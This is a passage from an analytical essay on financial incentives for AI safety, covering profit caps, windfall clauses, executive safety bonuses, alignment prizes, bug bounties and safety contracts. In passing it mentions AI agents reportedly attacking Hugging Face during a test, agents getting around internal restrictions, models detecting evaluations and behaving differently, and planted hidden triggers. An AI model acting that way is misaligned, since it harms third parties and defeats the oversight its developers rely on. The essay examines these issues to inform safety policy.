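A smaller payment makes the fast path less attractive because it reduces the lab's expected gain but not its loss from an accident. In the example, the lab prefers the careful path when the payment *B* is below about $267 million, where 0.3 × *B* equals 0.04 × $2 billion.

With a payment of $267 million, either path is worth only about $87 million to the lab before it pays for the work. If the work costs $100 million, the lab won't attempt the milestone, even though the careful path would benefit society by more than that. Reducing the payment is therefore a poor choice when the payer badly wants the milestone and the lab can't fund it from other income.

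One payer acting alone can't limit the total a lab stands to gain from a result. If four investors each promise $250 million for the same result, the lab stands to gain $1 billion. A lab worth $1 trillion would gain as much if its value rose by 0.1 per cent. Reducing a contract payment would make little difference to such a lab, because stock market investors might reward the same result with much more.

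A cap on total profits could limit these larger gains. OpenAI used one from 2019 until 2025. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and any profit beyond the caps would go to the charity that controlled the company. Suppose an investor who put in $10 million must choose between a strategy certain to return 50 times that sum and one with a 10 per cent chance of returning 1,000 times and otherwise nothing. Without a cap, the risky strategy returns $1 billion on average and the safe one $500 million. A cap of 100 times reduces the risky strategy's average return to $100 million and leaves the safe one's unchanged.

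The cap has no effect on smaller gambles. If the same investor could choose between a certain return of five times the investment and a 10 per cent chance of 90 times, the gamble would have the higher expected return with or without the cap. A cap this high discourages only bets on enormous profits, although these may include some of the most dangerous projects.

OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would replace its capped-profit structure with ordinary shares, and completed the change that October. Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when it seemed one company might dominate AGI, but not now that there were many strong AI companies. The charity received about 26 per cent of the new company and a right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. It therefore gained a share of profits at every level, and investors' returns were no longer capped. The change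 also shows how competition can undermine a voluntary cap, since a lab that needs a lot of money has to offer investors terms as good as its rivals' terms.

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, proposes a clause that would apply only to enormous profits. For example, a company might promise to give away half of any yearly profit above 1 per cent of the world's economic output (more than $1 trillion). Such a promise costs little today because it probably won't take effect. It would also narrow the gap between winning and losing a race to build the most powerful systems.

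*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that firms join a windfall clause more often when the race is more dangerous. This result depends on firms believing each other's promises. A company making trillions of dollars might be powerful enough to break its promise, or could move the profits to a business the promise didn't cover. The clause also gives a lab no reason to be careful when pursuing a milestone worth $1 billion.

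### What AI developers have agreed to do

The European Union's Code of Practice is the closest thing AI companies have to a rule on incentives. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes it as a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most advanced models, and Meta is not among the signatories.

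Under Measure 8.3 of the Code, published by the European Commission (2025), companies must promote a healthy risk culture. One of seven examples of how they could do this is giving risk staff incentives and enough independence "to discourage excessive systemic-risk-taking". The measure doesn't mention bonuses, shares, deferral or clawbacks. A lab could satisfy it in other ways, such as surveying staff anonymously about whether they feel able to raise concerns, and continue paying its evaluators mainly in shares.

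Under the Code, a large company can show that it has divided responsibilities properly by, among other things, assigning risk monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. An outside evaluator counts as independent only if it does not depend financially on the company. A strict reading would exclude a small evaluator that gets most of its income from the company it is testing.

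The Code also requires developers to decide in advance which levels of risk they would find unacceptable, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) explains. Under the Code, they should release a model only if its risks are acceptable, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If an investor's payment depends on a release in Europe, holding back the model also delays the payment. But developers set the risk levels themselves, so a lab that needs the money has a reason to set them high.

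Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. The companies will maintain internal controls, have an internal team check them, work with an outside auditor and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results, but none of the commitments mentions pay.

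The accord could provide the audit that a safety gate needs, but according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. If each lab chooses and pays its own auditor, the labs will be in much the same position as the Gujarat factories before the experiment. An investor who makes payment depend on such an audit would be wise to choose the auditor.

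State laws don't set terms for pay either. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also bars retaliation against employees who assess serious risks and requires large developers to give those employees an anonymous way to report concerns, which makes it harder to hide bad news. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which would reduce the value of the fast path in the example from $0.600 billion to $0.599 billion. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on safety plans and incident reports.

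The safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 cover dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the approval of releases. None of them makes anyone's bonus depend on compliance. A lab could add such a condition without waiting for a law, but it would have to decide who judges whether staff have complied.

Much of this responsibility would fall to company boards, whose members may also own shares. In its 2010 guidance on bankers' pay, the US Federal Reserve warned that pay that works well for shareholders may not be enough to protect a bank's safety. The same applies to an AI lab whose accidents would mostly harm outsiders. A board committee that considered only shareholders' interests could approve a bonus that rewards faster but riskier development.

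## Can safety be paid for in the same way?

Clawbacks and safety gates add a safety condition to a payment for something else. A payer can also reward a safety result directly, with a bonus for better security, a prize for a new safety method or a bounty for reporting a fault. This works best for results that someone can test, such as a device that resists tampering. A payer who rewards whatever is easiest to count may leave the worst dangers unmeasured.

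### Microsoft's security bonus

In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud service. A US government review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and that its security culture was inadequate. In May 2024 the company said it would base part of its senior leaders' pay on security. GeekWire describes this as part of an effort to appease regulators and lawmakers.

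Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked for a smaller cash bonus for the 2024 financial year because of the attacks. He received a bonus of $5.2 million, but his total pay rose by more than 60 per cent (Pringle, 2024).

The formal link began in the 2025 financial year, when security determined 10 per cent of Nadella's cash bonus, according to Microsoft's proxy statement to shareholders. Financial results determined 70 per cent, culture 10 per cent, and products and customers together the other 10 per cent. His target bonus was three times his $2.5 million salary, or $7.5 million, so security was worth $750,000 at target and $1.5 million at most. The board scored him at 140 per cent out of a possible 200 for security, which earned him $1.05 million.

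Nadella had much more to gain from growth than from security. His target share award was $50 million, which depended on revenue growth and on how Microsoft's shareholder returns compared with those of other large companies. Moving from the 60th to the 70th percentile of those companies over three years would add a quarter to the award, or $12.5 million at target, about 12 times what he earned for security. In the 2026 financial year his total pay fell by about $6 million to $90.6 million, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?* *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the fall to weaker revenue from Xbox, Microsoft's games business.

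The independent directors set the security score by judgement. Their published reasons include devoting the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security, starting a programme with European governments and helping more than 700 rural hospitals. They also credit Nadella with measurable progress in protecting Microsoft's systems, but give no figures for break-ins. Most of these reasons describe effort, and a company can employ thousands of security engineers and still miss a serious flaw. In July 2025, weeks after the financial year ended, attackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organisations.

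Directors may be generous when they score by judgement, as Pentagon officials were with award fees. Nadella scored between 140 and 160 per cent in the three categories that directors judged, and 117 per cent in the financial category, where a formula set the score. One executive's scores for one year are only weak evidence.

### No equivalent for AI safety

No leading AI lab has publicly tied its executives' pay to a measure of AI safety. Microsoft's pay scheme is probably the closest, but it concerns protection from hackers, not whether an AI model is dangerous.

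Shareholders don't appear to have voted on such a link either. At Meta's 2026 meeting, they rejected all ten shareholder proposals, according to Barchart (2026). A proposal for an annual vote on executive pay received about 27 per cent support, and one for a report on the oversight of AI data use received about 10 per cent. AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026) reports that the four shareholder proposals for Microsoft's meeting on 8 December 2026 concern climate, human rights, data activities in conflict zones and whether one person should be both chair and chief executive.

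A shareholder proposal to link pay to AI safety would probably fail. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* finds that shareholder proposals are "close to a dead letter", except on a few questions about how shareholders control a company. Some investors want fewer links between pay and goals of this kind. According to Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*, conservative shareholders' proposals on pay from 2024 to 2026 all asked companies to stop basing it on environmental, social and governance measures.

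There is a financial argument for linking bonuses to safety. Meta resisted shareholder activists' concerns about child safety for years, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle the matter, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (Wang, Kerber and Dastin, 2026). A $10 million safety bonus would have paid for itself if it had lowered the chance of an $18 billion settlement by 0.06 percentage points.

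The bonus would also work only if directors were willing to withhold it from a successful chief executive. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. They could also test whether a low safety score would survive one. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and that he returned four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Directors who remember this may find it easier to give a generous safety score.

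### The refinery with a good injury record

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers and injured about 180. Operators restarting part of the refinery had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. A faulty gauge showed less than 10 feet of liquid when the tower held more than 150. The liquid overflowed and its vapour ignited.

BP had been paying bonuses for safety at the refinery. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found that cost measures made up 50 per cent of the bonus and safety 10 per cent, the same weight that Microsoft later gave security. In 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries. In 2004 that rate was the lowest in the refinery's history, although three workers died there that year.

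A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined BP's five American refineries and reported in January 2007. It found that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic leaks, and that this had hindered its understanding of the risk. Gloves and handrails prevent cuts and falls, but preventing an explosion depends on working gauges, valves and alarms, so a refinery could neglect its equipment for years while its injury rate fell.

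The bonus was only part of the problem. The Chemical Safety Board also blamed cost cuts, worn equipment and tired operators, and a measure worth 10 per cent of a bonus may not have changed many decisions. The injury rate probably did more harm by reassuring managers than by affecting their bonuses. The Baker panel still recommended making a significant part of refinery managers' pay depend on process safety.

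Other companies later made the same mistake. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the oil rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 people, including nine Transocean employees. The company still called 2010 its best year for safety, based on its injury statistics, and paid its executives safety bonuses. After public criticism, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

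### What could falsely reassure an AI lab?

A high refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model turns down, could mislead an AI lab in the same way. Suppose a bonus depends on the model refusing 99.9 per cent of the harmful requests in a test. If a criminal makes 1,000 attempts, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. The lab could also raise its score by making the model refuse harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

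Refusal rates are also weak evidence of what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on a test that OpenAI had set. Training them to refuse more requests from criminals might not have stopped them.

A count of completed evaluations may be even less useful. A team can raise it by dividing one test into ten or choosing quick tests. The count also rises when a test finds a danger and the lab releases the model anyway.

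Serious accidents are so rare that even a record with none is weak evidence of safety. A lab with a 5 per cent chance of a serious accident each year has a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without one.

After Texas City, the oil industry developed measures that track the risk of explosions more closely. A 2010 standard from the American Petroleum Institute covers smaller leaks, activations of safety devices, and overdue inspections. An AI lab could likewise track how often its agents get around internal restrictions and how long known faults in its safeguards go unfixed. It could also plant a worrying result in a model's test data and measure how long it takes to reach someone who can stop the release.

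Staff can improve some of these figures by reporting fewer problems. A lab could discourage this by rewarding people who promptly report and fix a problem, and by cancelling the bonus of anyone who hides one. It would still need to check samples of the underlying records, because staff might report trivial problems to earn the reward.

### What alignment prizes have produced

Prizes for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have mostly been small. In late 2017 Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano ran the first round of the AI Alignment Prize. They received more than 40 entries and raised the total prize money from $5,000 to $15,000. Scott Garrabrant won $5,000 for classifying the ways a proxy for a goal can fail when someone tries hard to maximise it.

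In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, ran a contest on how to make an AI system reveal what it knows. Its example was an AI system guarding a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the owner sees nothing wrong. The AI system may know what happened, but the owner needs a way to train it to report the theft.

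The judges tested each proposal by looking for a situation in which it would fail. They received 197 proposals, awarded 32 of them between $5,000 and $20,000 each, and gave $1,000 each to another 24. The prizes totaled $274,000, about as much as OpenAI's average share-based pay per employee over two months. Nobody solved the problem, but some proposals gave the judges ideas and counterexamples they hadn't considered.

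The Inverse Scaling Prize, also in 2022, offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Such tasks might reveal dangers that grow as models improve. Entrants could measure whether larger models did worse, but reviewers had to judge how much each result mattered. They awarded $5,000 for each of 11 tasks and gave out none of the larger prizes, including the $100,000 grand prize. Google researchers then tested a larger model and found that performance recovered on six of the 11. A sponsor can therefore pay for a safety finding that is correct at the time but does not apply to the next model.

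A prize for safety research can also encourage capability development. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety awarded $250,000 to eight new safety benchmarks, including Cybench, which measures how well AI systems carry out hacking tasks. Evaluators need this information, but a developer could also use the benchmark to train a model to hack better.

### Bounties for reporting flaws

A bounty is a payment to outsiders who report a flaw in a system already in use. Software companies have long paid bounties for security faults, and some AI labs now also pay for reports of ways their models could cause harm. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on an online forum, compares three labs' programmes. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new technique that gets past its safeguards on dangerous biological questions. Google pays up to $20,000, mainly for faults that let its AI products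 take harmful actions or leak private data, and excludes cases where a model only produces forbidden text.

OpenAI's public programme had rewarded six reports when the post appeared, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post suggests this may be because OpenAI's systems have few such flaws, too few people know about the programme, or the company interprets its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts or why. A low number of paid bounties could therefore falsely reassure a board, as BP's injury rate did.

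OpenAI announced that a flaw must be reproducible at least half the time, although its rules allow exceptions for serious ones. But an attack that works one time in five has an 89 per cent chance of working at least once in ten attempts, so applying this rule strictly would exclude flaws that criminals could use. A better rule would base the payment on the harm an attacker could do with a realistic number of attempts.

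Bounties can find weaknesses that a lab's own staff have missed. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to defeat a new set of safeguards. Of 339 participants, four got through every level of the test, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. Anthropic could recognise a success because it had chosen the forbidden questions beforehand. The test doesn't show how the safeguards would perform against questions nobody had thought to include.

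A larger bounty could reward people who reveal dangers inside a lab. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. California's AI law has no such reward. If it paid whistleblowers 30 per cent of its maximum fine for one violation, they would receive $300,000, much less than some researchers would lose in unvested shares if they were dismissed.

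### Which safety results can a contract describe?

As with a capability payment, the sponsor needs to be able to check the result without trusting the person who produced it.

| Safety result | What could trigger payment | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware that lets a data centre run AI models but not train them | The device passes a published test and hired attackers fail to defeat it | Other attackers may find a way around it |
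| A method for finding hidden behaviour in a model | It finds behaviour that the sponsor planted | It may miss behaviour that arises by accident |
| A monitor for AI agents | It catches 95 per cent of planted harmful actions, with false alarms on at most 1 per cent of harmless ones | Real harmful actions may look different |
| A better theory of why models deceive people | Expert judges choose it as the best entry | Judges may prefer ideas they already like |
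| "Alignment solved" | No test that experts agree on | A mistaken award could encourage the release of a dangerous system |

The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have run a $50,000 contest for finding a hidden trigger in a model. Judging was easy because the organisers had planted the trigger themselves. A monitor that flags harmful actions by AI agents needs a limit on false alarms, because a program that flagged every action would catch all the harmful ones. If agents took a million harmless actions a day, even a 1 per cent limit would allow 10,000 false alarms a day.

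A claim to have solved alignment is much harder to test. A model that behaves well in every test may have detected that it was being tested, or may behave differently once it becomes more capable. Some supporters of large prizes have suggested offering billions of dollars and letting a varied panel of safety researchers decide who wins. Suppose only one claim in 100 is correct, and the panel approves 95 per cent of correct claims and 5 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 claims, it would approve 95 correct ones and 495 wrong, so about five in six of its approvals would be mistakes. With billions of dollars at stake, entrants would also have a strong reason to look for arguments that persuade the panel.

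The hardware in the table may suit an advance purchase commitment, a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets a published standard. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has argued for refitting data centres so that they can only run existing models, which could help countries check whether others are keeping to a limit on training.

Suppose a device would cost $60 million to develop and $1,000 to make. Without a commitment, the developer might spend the $60 million and then find that buyers offer only slightly more than $1,000 each. Governments could instead promise to buy 100,000 devices at $2,000 each if the device passes a test, and to pay nothing if it fails. A developer that passes would receive $100 million more than the devices cost to make. With a 70 per cent chance of passing, its expected return is $70 million, enough to justify the investment.

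Vaccines provide the best-known precedent. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation began a $1.5 billion commitment to help buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers had to meet published standards and cap their long-term price in return for a higher price on some doses. By 2020 more than 150 million children had received the vaccines. However, some vaccines were already far along in development when the commitment began, and there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of those children would have received them without it.

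An AI safety device would also face opponents who want to defeat it. Its sponsors would need to pay for new attacks on it after buying it, and withhold part of the developer's payment until it had resisted those attacks for a few years.

### Paying researchers for their time

Grants and salaries pay for safety research whether or not it succeeds. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025, with grants of up to £1 million. The sponsor bears the cost of failure, but researchers can work on questions that have no test yet.

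A prize can cost less than grants when researchers know their own chances of success better than the sponsor does. Suppose a year of work costs $100,000. Half of the researchers have a 40 per cent chance of producing a useful result, half have a 10 per cent chance, and the sponsor can't tell them apart. If it gives grants at random, a quarter of them succeed, so each result costs $400,000. With a $300,000 prize for each result, the stronger researchers expect $120,000 and enter, while the weaker ones expect $30,000 and don't. Each result then costs the sponsor $300,000.

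But the researchers have to work for a year without knowing whether they will be paid, so prizes suit people with savings or another salary better than a student with rent to pay. If the stronger researchers will take that risk only for a prize of $450,000, grants are cheaper.

Prizes also let a sponsor keep its money invested until someone succeeds. At a return of 15 per cent a year, $10 million becomes about $20 million in five years. Holding the money back is a poor choice if labs need the safety method within two years and nobody can afford to start without a grant.

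Negative results are another reason to pay for time. A researcher who shows that a popular safeguard doesn't work may prevent a serious accident, but would earn nothing from a prize for a working safeguard. Someone on a salary can report the failure without losing pay. HHMI tolerated early failures from the biologists it funded, and safety researchers probably need the same freedom when they don't yet know what a good result would look like.

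A sponsor can use both methods in turn. It could pay a team for two years to work out how to test whether a model is hiding what it knows, then have other researchers try to fool the test. It would offer a prize for passing the test only if those researchers failed.
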